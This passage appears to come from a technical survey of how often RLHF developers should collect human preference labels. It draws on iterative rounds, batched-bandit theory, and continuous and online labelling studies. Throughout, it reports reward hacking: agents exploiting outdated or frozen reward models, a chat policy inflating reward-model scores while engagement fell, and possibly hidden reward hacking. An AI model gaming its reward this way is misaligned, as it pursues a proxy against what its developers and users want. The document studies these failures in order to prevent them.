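*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds. In each round, Meta's developers collected new comparisons between answers from two different models, using harder prompts as the models improved. They trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. They trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy on the comparisons themselves, and mainly used the latest batches because those answers were more like what the current policy writes. Old comparisons can still help a reward model predict what people like, but they are less useful for training a policy that would no longer give either answer.

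Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *CharacterFlywheel* how quickly a reward model goes out of date in a product. Between January 2024 and April 2025, they trained 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, aiming to increase how many people used the characters and how much. The results are therefore evidence on whether rounds can keep raising a chosen measure, but they don't show whether that measure, engagement, was good for users.

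The table gives the accuracy of four of their reward models on comparisons from four batches. Each model was trained on all labels up to a date in 2024.

| Labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
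| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was right about 72% to 74% of the time on the newest batch in its training data and 56% to 62% of the time on the next one, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining with the new batch restored accuracy on that batch and barely lowered it on older ones. The retrained model did as well on the new pairs as its predecessor had done on earlier pairs, so the drop did not happen simply because the pairs had become harder to judge.

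The September model was no worse on the December batch than on the October one. Whatever made it inaccurate had happened within 25 days, but the table doesn't show how quickly. Policy drift may be only part of the cause, because the prompts came from changing user traffic and some of the answers came from a pool of other models or from rewriting. Even so, by the end of each month, a developer on a monthly schedule would have been using a reward model not much better than chance on new comparisons.

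Nie and colleagues also found that testing a reward model on pairs with only one label each can miss an improvement. On test pairs with one randomly chosen label, training the model on new labels raised its accuracy by at most about one point, from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three labellers agreed, accuracy rose by about four points, from 66.8% to around 71%. Paying three people to label each test pair may be worthwhile when the result decides whether a reward model goes into use.

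#### A round that went too far

Version 12 shows what can happen between pauses. Its win rate against the previous version was 70.7% when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%. When scored by a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, its win rate was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, while breadth barely changed. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

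The team changed its labelling guidelines and data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions. It also decided that the reward model's preference for a new version should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, and engagement rose again. The evidence for these particular numbers is weak, since it rests on one failure and three successes, and the data changed at the same time. But the limit does give each round a stopping point that a schedule alone would not provide.

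A separate test compared two reinforcement learning runs that started from the same checkpoint, one using prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other using prompts from earlier versions. The run with recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. A pause is therefore a chance to collect new prompts as well as new labels, at least for a chat model, whose own earlier replies form part of each prompt.

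### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

A product team can't easily repeat a year of development on another schedule. Wolf and colleagues compared ways of running rounds in a simulation, with a gold reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled 1,000 comparisons, the researchers trained a proxy reward model, and the policy trained against that proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. The researchers ran every condition with eight random seeds, except one with four.

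The KL penalty was very weak. With a coefficient of 0.0001, it lowered the average score of a policy 200 nats from its starting point by only 0.02. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the rounds with almost nothing else constraining the policy.

They varied three choices:

- **The labels:** train each proxy on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds.
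- **The reward:** use the latest proxy, combine the scores of all the proxies so far, or average their parameters into one model.
- **The starting policy:** begin each round from the original supervised model, from the last round's finished policy, or from a blend of the last round's starting and finished policies.

After one round, the policy's gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below zero. When the researchers restarted the policy each round, all three ways of choosing labels prevented this collapse by the fourth round. Pooling all the labels worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round.

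Combining reward models made little difference with the smaller proxies. Averaging all the proxies' scores worked about as well as using the latest proxy alone, but took more computing. With 160-million-parameter proxies, both averaging and the more cautious method of using the lowest score were, by round four, working nearly as well as pooling the labels. Pooling is simpler, but it requires training on a larger dataset each round.

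The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, though the improvement slowed after about three. Every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round. At high KL, the distribution of proxy scores also continued to drift from the distribution of gold scores in every round, even where their averages were close, so a developer who compared only the averages would have missed the drift.

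*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes conditions under which feedback rounds can instead strengthen the errors that a policy exploits. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. A small reward model does not always lead to this failure, since Wolf and colleagues' proxies improved despite being far smaller than the gold model.

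#### Fresh labels or just more labels

With pooling, the fourth proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons and the first on 1,000, so part of the fourth's advantage must come from having more data. The increase may have mattered a great deal, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Wolf and colleagues' first round was below that level and their pooled third round was above it.

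The other two ways of choosing labels kept the training set at 1,000 comparisons throughout, which helps separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels. Both also avoided the collapse and clearly beat round one. Since these proxies had no more data than the first, the improvement has to come from which answers were labelled. Fresh labels therefore helped even without more data, and adding more labels helped further.

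No condition in this experiment used all 4,000 labels on the starting policy's answers in a single campaign, so the experiment doesn't show how much a developer with a fixed number of labels gains by splitting them across four campaigns. The equal-size test by Bai and colleagues comes closest to measuring this, and its result favours splitting. That test used real labellers and large models but tried only one mixture, while this experiment repeated many conditions with tiny models and a simulated labeller.

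Pooling probably has another advantage when the policy restarts each round. The latest labels cover answers from a finished policy, but the new policy starts out writing like the supervised model again and changes gradually from there. Pooling trains the proxy on answers from several stages of that change instead of only the last.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

At each pause, developers can train a fresh policy against the new reward model or continue training the old one. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

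The new reward model can penalize an exploit, but the policy also needs better answers to replace it. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the policy already produces occasionally. After long optimization, the policy's answers vary less, so better alternatives rarely come up and PPO has little to reinforce. Low variety also makes the next batch of labels less useful, because a choice between two nearly identical answers gives the reward model very little information.

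The blended starting point is a compromise. If θ₀ stands for the parameters at the start of the last round and θ₁ for those at its end, the next round starts from

(1 − η)θ₀ + ηθ₁

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is the same as continuing, and smaller values undo more of the last round. Blended policies improved steadily on average, especially with the larger proxy, but blending couldn't rescue the seeds that had overoptimized badly. Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might match restarting after more rounds.

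Restarting is common. Bai and colleagues trained a new model each time, and Meta's developers went back to the base model for every new version of Llama 2. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes the same approach for an AI agent that operates a computer. The developers update the demonstrations and practice tasks between runs, then start each new model's supervised training from the same checkpoint. This carries improvements forward through the data without carrying over any drift from the previous run. The agent learned from demonstrations and tasks with checkable results, so its training is analogous to preference labelling but isn't direct evidence about it.

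Restarting the policy each round takes extra compute. In four rounds of 6,000 steps, the final policy is trained for only 6,000, and the other 18,000 are used to produce answers for people to label. A restarted policy also can't move further from the supervised model than one round allows, which Wolf and colleagues consider a real limitation.

Continuing works better when the policy has not yet overoptimized. DeepSeek-R1's developers replaced the reference policy every 400 steps during a single run, and Ackermann and colleagues got better summaries by measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy. In both cases a policy built successfully on its recent progress, although neither is quite the same as continuing after a pause for new human labels.

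Developers have to time the pauses more carefully if the policy continues after each one than if it restarts. With a restart, a late pause wastes some computing, and the answers that exploit the reward model may even be useful to label because they show its mistakes clearly. If the policy continues, a late pause can ruin every later round, so the developer has to pause before the gold reward peaks, which is hard to do on a fixed schedule.

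### How many rounds theory asks for

Updating a language model after every new label would be expensive, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) treats RLHF as a series of large batches. In each batch, the developer updates the policy using all the labels so far and then collects many new comparisons on its answers. This resembles the *batched bandit* problem, which has a well-developed theory of how many batches a learner needs.

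In a bandit problem, a learner makes T choices in a row and each time sees the reward only for the action it took. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. In the batched version, the learner divides the T choices into batches beforehand. It follows one policy, possibly randomized, throughout each batch and sees the rewards only when the batch ends. A clinical trial works like this when doctors treat a group of patients together and study the results before planning the next phase.

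#### Why so few batches can be enough

After n observations, a learner's estimate of an action's value is typically off by about 1/√n, so a policy based on these estimates may lose about that much on each choice. Over T choices, even a learner that updates after every choice has worst-case regret of order √T. A batched learner therefore matches it, up to a constant factor, if no single batch loses much more than √T.

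Suppose one pause comes after t choices and the next after u. The batch between them has fewer than u choices, and each loses up to about 1/√t, so the batch loses at most u/√t. Setting this equal to √T gives

u = √(T · t)

If the rule starts from t = 1, the kth pause comes at T^(1 − 2^−k). If each choice uses one label and T = 100,000, the first four pauses come after about 316, 5,600, 23,700 and 48,700 labels. The gaps grow because the estimates improve, so after 23,700 labels the learner can keep the same policy for another 25,000.

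On a logarithmic scale, each pause falls halfway between the previous one and T. The number of pauses needed to get within a factor of two of T is the logarithm of the logarithm of T, which is about four for 100,000 labels. Squaring the budget to 10 billion labels adds only one pause.

*Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (Ruan, Yang and Zhou, 2021) proved a result of this kind for problems closer to RLHF. There, d numbers describe each action, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The available actions can differ at each choice, as possible answers differ between prompts. With M batches, regret grows as T^(1/(2(1 − 2^−M))), apart from logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on d and the number of actions. For T = 100,000, this power of T takes the following values.

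| Pauses | Batches | Exponent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2,150 |
| 2 | 3 | 4/7 | 720 |
| 3 | 4 | 8/15 | 460 |
| 4 | 5 | 16/31 | 380 |
| No limit | No limit | 1/2 | 316 |

The first pause removes 98% of the loss, and the fourth removes less than a fifth of what remains. Wolf and colleagues' gains flattened similarly after three rounds, and Llama 2's five versions are close to the number the double logarithm gives for 1.4 million labels. Neither match is strong evidence, because many processes have diminishing returns and Meta's developers gave other reasons for their schedule.

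#### Changing the policy only when there is enough new information

The small number of batches depends on the descriptions of the available actions being drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If an adversary picks them, a learner with batches fixed in advance needs at least on the order of √T batches, or about 316 for 100,000 labels, according to a 2020 result that Ruan and colleagues cite. The adversary can wait until a batch begins and then present a kind of choice that the learner has not seen, and the learner cannot change its policy until the batch ends.

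*Rare policy switching* avoids this. The learner sees every reward as it comes and may change its policy at any time, but only a limited number of times in total. In one standard method, the learner changes its policy whenever its accumulated information has doubled since the last change. If there is only one unknown number to estimate, information is the number of observations. The learner then changes its policy after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on observations, which makes 17 changes in 100,000 observations.

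With d unknown weights, the learner can gather information in d directions, and the amount in each can double many times. This leads to about d log T changes in total, which Ruan and colleagues proved is close to the fewest possible. For ten dimensions and 100,000 labels, that is more than a hundred changes. Many reward models compute their score from several thousand internal features, which would mean tens of thousands of changes. That would hardly be rare, although the number of directions that matter in practice may be much smaller.

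Under this rule, the timing of policy changes depends on which answers get labeled. A thousand more labels on familiar answers add little to the large amount of information already collected, but a few labels on a new kind of answer can double the information in a direction that had almost none. The learner therefore changes its policy soon after something new appears, whereas a learner with fixed batches waits for its next scheduled update.

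### Where the comparison with bandits breaks down

RLHF most resembles a batched bandit when the developer restarts the policy and pools the labels. Each round's finished policy depends on all the labels so far, and it stays fixed while people label its answers. But the developer has to produce that policy by optimizing against an imperfect reward model, and the theorems don't cover what happens during that optimization.

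A bandit learner uses the same policy throughout a batch, so its loss per choice stays constant. During an RL run the policy keeps changing, and past the peak each further step makes it worse. Suppose that, on the illustrative curve from Gao and colleagues' formula, the policy reaches the peak at the fourth pause, after 48,700 labels, and that its distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of labels. If it continued against the same reward model until label 100,000, a wait that would be acceptable in a bandit problem, it would lose about 42% of its gain.

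The theorems also assume that the learner has the right kind of reward function and only needs to find its weights. Under that assumption, errors shrink steadily and later pauses matter less. If some error always remains, as Ackermann and colleagues expect, each retraining partly refits the model to wherever the policy has moved, so later pauses may be as valuable as early ones. Nie and colleagues' results suggest the same, since successive retrainings raised accuracy on the newest batch by 15, 17 and 12 points, with little sign of diminishing returns. Wolf and colleagues' gains did diminish, but their simulated labeller and set of prompts never changed. Three or four rounds may be enough for a fixed task, but a product whose users and prompts change will probably need new labels for as long as training continues.

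It is less clear whether the adversarial result applies. Developers usually draw training prompts at random, as in the favourable case, but optimization steers the answers toward ones that the reward model overrates. No outside opponent picks the answers, so the requirement of √T batches doesn't carry over directly, but relying on the double logarithm would still be unwise.

In bandit theory, the losses from every round also count. A developer who shows drafts only to paid labellers cares mainly about the final policy and can accept bad answers in early rounds. Losses during training matter more to a team that tests each version on real users, as Meta did with its chat characters.

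The earliest pause in the bandit schedule is impractical because it comes after 316 labels, too few for a useful reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A developer could start with 2,000 labels and apply the same spacing rule, which would put the next pauses at about 14,100, 37,600 and 61,300. The gaps would still lengthen as labels accumulate, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

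For a few batches to be enough, each one must also be informative. Much of Ruan and colleagues' proof concerns how to choose actions within a batch so that the observations cover every direction that might matter later. A policy near the end of an RL run does roughly the reverse, producing a narrow range of answers that are likely to score well. Labelling answers from several snapshots at once, as Anthropic did, or pairing answers from different models, as Meta did for Llama 3, widens the range. Neither method guarantees that the labels cover what the next policy will write.

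A labelling schedule therefore needs a separate limit on how far the policy may move in each round. Meta's 65% ceiling and a KL budget that resets at each pause are two such limits. Either can end a round before its planned date, and the developer then has to leave the policy idle or collect the labels early.

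## Collecting labels continuously

Scheduling the rounds closer together gives the policy less time to exploit each reward model. At the extreme, people label the policy's outputs throughout the run, and developers update the reward model with every small batch of labels. The developers then don't have to predict when exploitation will begin, because the policy never trains for long against an outdated reward model.

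### Three processes at once

This approach is older than RLHF for chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to increase the reward model's score.
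2. The software picked pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far, and the first process used the updated version.

People answered the average question in 3 to 5 seconds. Each of the eight robotics tasks used 700 human answers, which is 35 to 58 minutes of work, and each of the seven Atari games used 5,500. An Atari run took about a day and needed roughly five hours of labelling, so a few contractors could easily keep up. The robotics agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

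The labels came quickly at first and then more slowly. In the robotics tasks, people gave a quarter of the labels before training began, on the behaviour of a policy that acted at random. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The rate is therefore half its initial value after 2 million frames and a tenth after 18 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start and enough later labels to correct it when the agent reached new situations. As in the batched bandit schedule, the learner gets most of its corrections early. This schedule works if the policy's behaviour changes less as training goes on, which is more plausible for one game than for a product that keeps changing.

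For Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. Pooling all labels suited Wolf and colleagues' policies, which were restarted, but when a policy never restarts, labels on behaviour it no longer shows are less useful.

Continuous updates also change the reward while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. For the robots, they also adjusted a bonus for varied behaviour, because a policy that has stopped exploring can't respond when the reward changes. In Atari, they trained the reward model for a while before the policy started learning, so that the policy was less likely to learn something from an untrained reward model that it could not unlearn.

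Progress on one robotics task was irregular because a contractor did not keep to the usual labelling schedule. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The paper suggests mistakes, disagreements between contractors and uneven labelling rates as possible reasons. If someone labels a thousand clips in one sitting and then takes a day off, many of the labels will cover the same brief stage of training.

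### What happens when the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that collected all the labels at the start, from a program that knew the true reward instead of from people. The agents did poorly, even though the label budget was about the same. In Pong, where a player scores by hitting a ball past the opponent, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

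The Pong experiment is one of the few in this literature to test when to label on an equal budget. But it probably overstates the benefit of continuous labelling for language models. The early labels covered an agent pressing buttons at random, which would seldom have scored a point, so the reward model had little chance to learn that scoring was good. A language model that already answers questions passably gives labellers much more useful output to judge from the start.

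Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a test that avoids this problem. They trained agents on nine games, using an expert player's demonstrations and up to 6,800 labels per run, mostly from a program that had access to the score. They then ran the frozen-reward test on all nine games, using the reward model from each game's most successful run. This is the same test described earlier for one Atari game.

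The frozen reward model had already learned from a full run's labels, but none of the new agents trained with it did significantly better than the original ones. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, because they found behaviour that the reward model overrated and there were no new labels to correct it. A different agent can evidently find different loopholes, so labels gathered during one run don't fully protect the next, even when they include many on skilled play.

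Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. In runs where labeling continued, the game score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

#### How continuous it was

In these experiments the reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps of play at a time, and a full run had 500 such iterations. The program labelled new clips after every iteration. Human labels arrived about every six hours, or every 12 iterations, so "continuous" labelling by people meant about 42 small rounds over a ten-day run. The policy kept training during these rounds.

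The label rate fell here too, by a factor of 11 over the run, from about 53 pairs of clips per iteration to about 5. The clips were a random sample of the agent's play, so an exploit that took up 1% of the play would appear in about one labelled clip per iteration early on, but only about once in ten iterations, or a million steps, near the end. A developer who expects exploitation late in a run should therefore hesitate to copy this schedule, even though it suits the early stages of learning.

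Collecting labels throughout training also works only if the labeller can recognize the exploit. Most of these labels came from a program that had access to the score and so could not be fooled, but people can be fooled when they judge long answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that as a policy and a reward model adapt to each other, they may settle on a better-hidden form of reward hacking.

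### Fresh answers without fresh labels

Researchers call training "online" when the policy learns from its own current answers, whether or not people judge them. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how much the current answers contribute without new labels.

The experiments used four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, with an 11-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judgment. The offline method trained a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The online method trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same comparisons, then used it to label pairs of answers from the current policy. Both methods used the same loss function, and neither received new gold labels. The online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence,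 and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

The online policy's advantage seems to depend largely on the order of its data. An online policy writes answers throughout its development, so the researchers tested whether the greater variety of its data could explain the advantage. They saved every pair from an online run, with its verdict, and trained a new policy on them. In the original order, the new policy learned the same things as the online one. In random order, most of the advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets. A little shuffling did no harm, but beyond some point performance dropped.

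When the researchers trained the starting policy on pairs written by a finished online policy, with gold labels, its win rate stayed low, so better answers were not the explanation either. Pairs that included an answer from the starting policy improved it more. Comparisons seem to help a policy most when they involve answers it might give at that stage.

The disadvantage of shuffled data depends on the training method. When the researchers trained the policy to imitate the preferred answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. The gap between shuffled and ordered data was clear on three datasets, and it was smaller for larger policies on two of them.

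Tang and colleagues explain part of the advantage of online training, but they don't show that people need to keep labelling, because their preference model never changed. Its accuracy on the policy's answers fell as training went on, and every policy eventually overoptimized.

Their shuffling test also suggests that slightly old data may be good enough. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the age of the data adjustable. A copy of the policy writes the training answers, and developers refresh the copy after every s updates. Training is fully online at s = 1, and a larger s allows older answers. Developers could adjust the age of human labels in the same way.

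### A test with up to 200,000 labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a study at Google DeepMind, compared labelling schedules on a much larger scale. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open language model. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human labellers. For each pair of answers, it calculated the probability that each would be preferred, then chose one at random according to those probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as people's are.

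The researchers used 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, with one label per prompt, and compared four methods.

| Method | Policy that wrote the labelled answers | Reward model and policy updates | Choice of pair to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | One training run after all the labels | Two random answers |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest round | New training runs from the start every 400 batches, using all labels so far | Two random answers |
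| Online | Current policy | Small updates after every batch | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Small updates after every batch | The most informative pair out of 16 |

The periodic method collected 25,600 labels per round, so collecting 200,000 labels takes about eight rounds. The online method, at the other extreme, updated both models more than 3,000 times.

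Asghari and colleagues use "offline" differently from Tang and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues' offline policy learned from its own current answers, scored by a fixed reward model, but got no new labels. Tang and colleagues would call that policy online. The gap between Asghari and colleagues' methods is therefore in addition to the one Tang and colleagues measured.

#### What happens after each batch

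In the online method, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. The simulator compares two answers per prompt, and the reward model makes one small adjustment to fit the 64 choices. The policy then takes two small steps, the first using answers to the same prompts, including the pairs just compared. For the second, it writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts, which receive no labels. The updated reward model scores these answers, and the policy learns from the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones.

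For a pair of answers Y and Y′, the reward model estimates the probability p that the labeller prefers Y. The policy's training signal for Y is p − ½. If p = 0.8, the signal is +0.3, which makes Y more likely. The update also uses the pair in reverse order, so Y′ gets a signal of −0.3 and becomes less likely.

The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from a moving average of its own recent parameters, so, like DeepSeek-R1's penalty, it slows drift without limiting how far the policy can eventually move. Preventing exploitation therefore depends more on frequent labels than it would with a fixed reference.

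#### Why the policy collapsed anyway

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improve for a while and then collapse. Developers can go back to a version saved before the collapse, or delay it by training with smaller steps, but in their tests both remedies gave worse results than their own solution. They added a small positive number ε, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every training signal:

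p − ½ + ε

With ε = 0.05, chosen only for illustration, the signals in the example become +0.35 and −0.25. Without the nudge, the two signals always add up to zero, so training pushes one answer down as strongly as it pushes the other up. The nudge makes the policy slightly more likely to give the answers it already gives.

This helps, plausibly because lowering an answer's probability doesn't determine which other answers become more likely. The probability can always shrink further, and what is lost may go to answers nobody would choose, including nonsense. The nudge keeps some of it on answers the policy currently writes.

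This weakens the simplest argument for continuous labelling. The nudge prevented the collapse by changing how the policy learns, without adding labels or changing the reward model's training. An outdated reward model was therefore probably not the main cause, and buying more labels may not fix a fall in performance during an online run.

The reward model was still useful. When the researchers updated the policy directly from each batch of choices, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than the offline method but much worse than the online one. A reward model lets each label influence many unlabelled answers.

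#### Choosing the most informative pair

The information-directed method requests labels for pairs whose reward estimates are uncertain. To estimate this uncertainty, it adds an *ensemble*, a group of 100 slightly different scorers that share most of the reward model. Each scorer adds the output of two small networks to the main score. One network has random weights that never change, and the other is trained on the labels. At first, the random networks make the scores differ. As labels arrive, the trainable networks learn to offset the random ones, so the scores converge for answers similar to those already labelled and still differ for others. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.

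Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every scorer estimates the probability that the labeller prefers the first answer, and the method selects the pair whose estimates have the greatest variance for labelling. If all the scorers estimate 0.5, the variance is zero, and there is little to learn from a label because the estimates already agree. If half of them estimate 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but a label would show which half is wrong.

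In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection will often waste labels on pairs like the first.

Choosing clips by ensemble disagreement worked poorly in the Atari work. Christiano and colleagues used three reward models and found that it hurt performance on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice, and it slowed reward model updates, so they dropped it. The new method works better, perhaps because it has far more scorers and adds randomness to keep them from agreeing too early. Choosing by disagreement may also help more with language models, because many of their answers to a prompt differ only in wording.

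Asking humans for feedback often is not enough if they are given the wrong answers to compare. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some methods designed to explore can keep comparing two equally poor answers for an extremely long time while almost never trying the good one.

#### Ten times fewer labels

Every alternative did much better than the offline method, and the information-directed method did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's performance with 200,000.

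Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match the offline method at 1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where w is the win rate against the starting policy, n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants. They then extended the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they had tested.

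The projected gain is very sensitive to b because it grows as a power of n that depends on the ratio of the two methods' values of b. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, this ratio has to be about 2.2. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230. The projection also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%, but it would level off sooner if the reward model couldn't fully represent people's preferences. Only the tenfold gain has been measured, so the thousandfold projection is a reason to run a larger experiment.

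### How much of the gain comes from timing

The offline and information-directed methods behind the tenfold figure differ in more than the timing of their labels. The information-directed method also chose its pairs carefully, used the nudge and had a different kind of reward model. The researchers developed each method separately by trial and error, so some may be better tuned than others.

The comparison between the online and periodic methods comes closer to testing the schedule, because neither used the ensemble, but the methods still differed in other ways. The online method kept training the same policy throughout, while the periodic method restarted its policy every round. The online policy also learned from contrasts between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers instead of from random pairs. For every batch of 64 labels, it took two steps with four pairings per prompt. The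 offline recipe, which the periodic method repeats on more data each round, took one step with two pairings per prompt. Any of these differences could speed up learning even if people gave labels equally often.

The headline comparison also omits the most obvious rival, a periodic learner with a shorter period. The periodic learner in the comparison has a period of 25,600 labels, so it has not finished its first round when the information-directed method reaches 20,000. Pausing every 2,000 labels would have given it up to ten rounds by then, which might have closed some of the gap.

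Asghari and colleagues write that periodic updating helps more as the interval between updates gets shorter. They cite the Anthropic work by Bai and colleagues for the general benefit of periodic updating, but their own experiments used only one interval. The claim is reasonable, but testing it would require running the same method with the same number of labels and changing only the interval.

The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the results, so a method that quickly learned the simulator's quirks would score well even if people disliked the answers. The researchers chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be complex, as people's are. This makes the learning problem more realistic, but the simulator could still be wrong about what people want. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn one judge's preferences from far fewer labels,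 but weaker evidence that collecting labels continuously prevents exploitation that a human would object to.

### Shorter intervals and the three-round plateau

The claim that shorter periods help seems to conflict with the plateau after about three rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but both could be true in several ways.

Wolf and colleagues' plateau occurs when a developer adds more rounds and more labels together, while Asghari and colleagues' claim is about dividing a given number of labels into smaller portions. So a fourth round could add little even if splitting the first three rounds' labels into ten portions would have helped.

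The policy also moved much further between reward model updates in the smaller experiment, taking 6,000 steps against each reward model, while the online Gemma policy took two. If the damage comes from how far a policy moves against a fixed reward model, results from four long rounds are weak evidence about thousands of very short ones.

Reward model size may also matter. Wolf and colleagues' tiny reward models may have learned most of what they could from a few thousand labels, while a 9-billion-parameter reward model can keep learning from new ones. Restarting the policy every round also limited its gains.

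Short intervals should be especially useful when the learner chooses which pairs to have labeled. If an ensemble chose 25,600 pairs without any updates in between, many of them would probably be nearly redundant, because the scorers would keep disagreeing about the same features. After an update, the ensemble can choose pairs that test other features. Random selection doesn't have this advantage, so the interval then matters mainly because the policy keeps changing.

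A developer with a small reward model and randomly chosen pairs may therefore gain little from more than a few rounds, while one who picks pairs by uncertainty has a better reason to update often. This is an inference from differences between studies, since no experiment here varies only the interval.

### The cost of never pausing

Short intervals are practical only if each update takes little compute. The periodic method retrains both models from scratch each round on all the labels collected so far. If compute is proportional to the number of labels, eight rounds take 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 units, compared with 8 for a single run on all the labels. In general, N rounds take (N + 1)/2 times as much compute as a single run. Retraining after every batch of 64 would take more than 1,500 times as much, so the online method makes small adjustments instead.

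*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives some theoretical support for this shortcut. It shows that if a reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, it can learn from one label at a time without keeping the earlier ones, and still have the same kind of guarantee as refitting on all the labels. The proof doesn't cover a reward model whose features also change during training, as Gemma's did.

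*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt to train language models with continuous human labels. Continuous labelling was necessary for the researchers' best results on summarization, but it had serious disadvantages. The software had to run labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning together, which made it difficult to work on one part at a time. Label quality was also harder to check, and as a result the researchers failed to notice and penalize at least one unwanted behaviour. They decided to collect labels in batches in future, partly because a batch can take much longer to come back, which leaves time for checks. They also mention earlier work on a restricted dialogue task, in which batched and continuous training performed about equally well in simulation.

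In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the labels arrived immediately. If each batch of 64 instead took an hour to come back from real labellers, and the policy waited for it, collecting 20,000 labels would take about 13 days and 200,000 about 130. A developer could shorten this by sending out later batches before the earlier ones return, as the Atari researchers did. With 16 batches out at a time and two policy steps per batch, labels would arrive about 32 steps after their batch was sent out.

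A delay of that size may well be harmless, since Tang and colleagues' policies tolerated some shuffling and Ibarz and colleagues trained through six-hour delays. How long a delay a large language model tolerates is unknown, and probably depends on how fast the policy is changing. Developers of a live product can use its users' reactions, which arrive all the time, instead of hiring labellers, but these reactions show what users respond to, which may differ from what is good for them.

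Continuous labelling also uses up labels when the reward model is doing well. The information-directed method selects which pair people compare, but it still requires one comparison for every labelled prompt, 64 per batch, even when its scorers agree on all 120 pairs for a prompt.

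## Asking only when the reward model is unsure

Developers could save those comparisons by having the software skip any pair whose outcome the reward model can already predict. The software would then request labels mostly when the policy produces unfamiliar answers, without anyone setting a schedule.

A human label carries little information when the reward model can already predict it. If the model gives each of two answers a 50% chance of winning, the label carries one bit. If it correctly gives one answer a 99% chance, the label carries 0.08 bits, so twelve such labels carry about as much information as one label from a 50/50 comparison.

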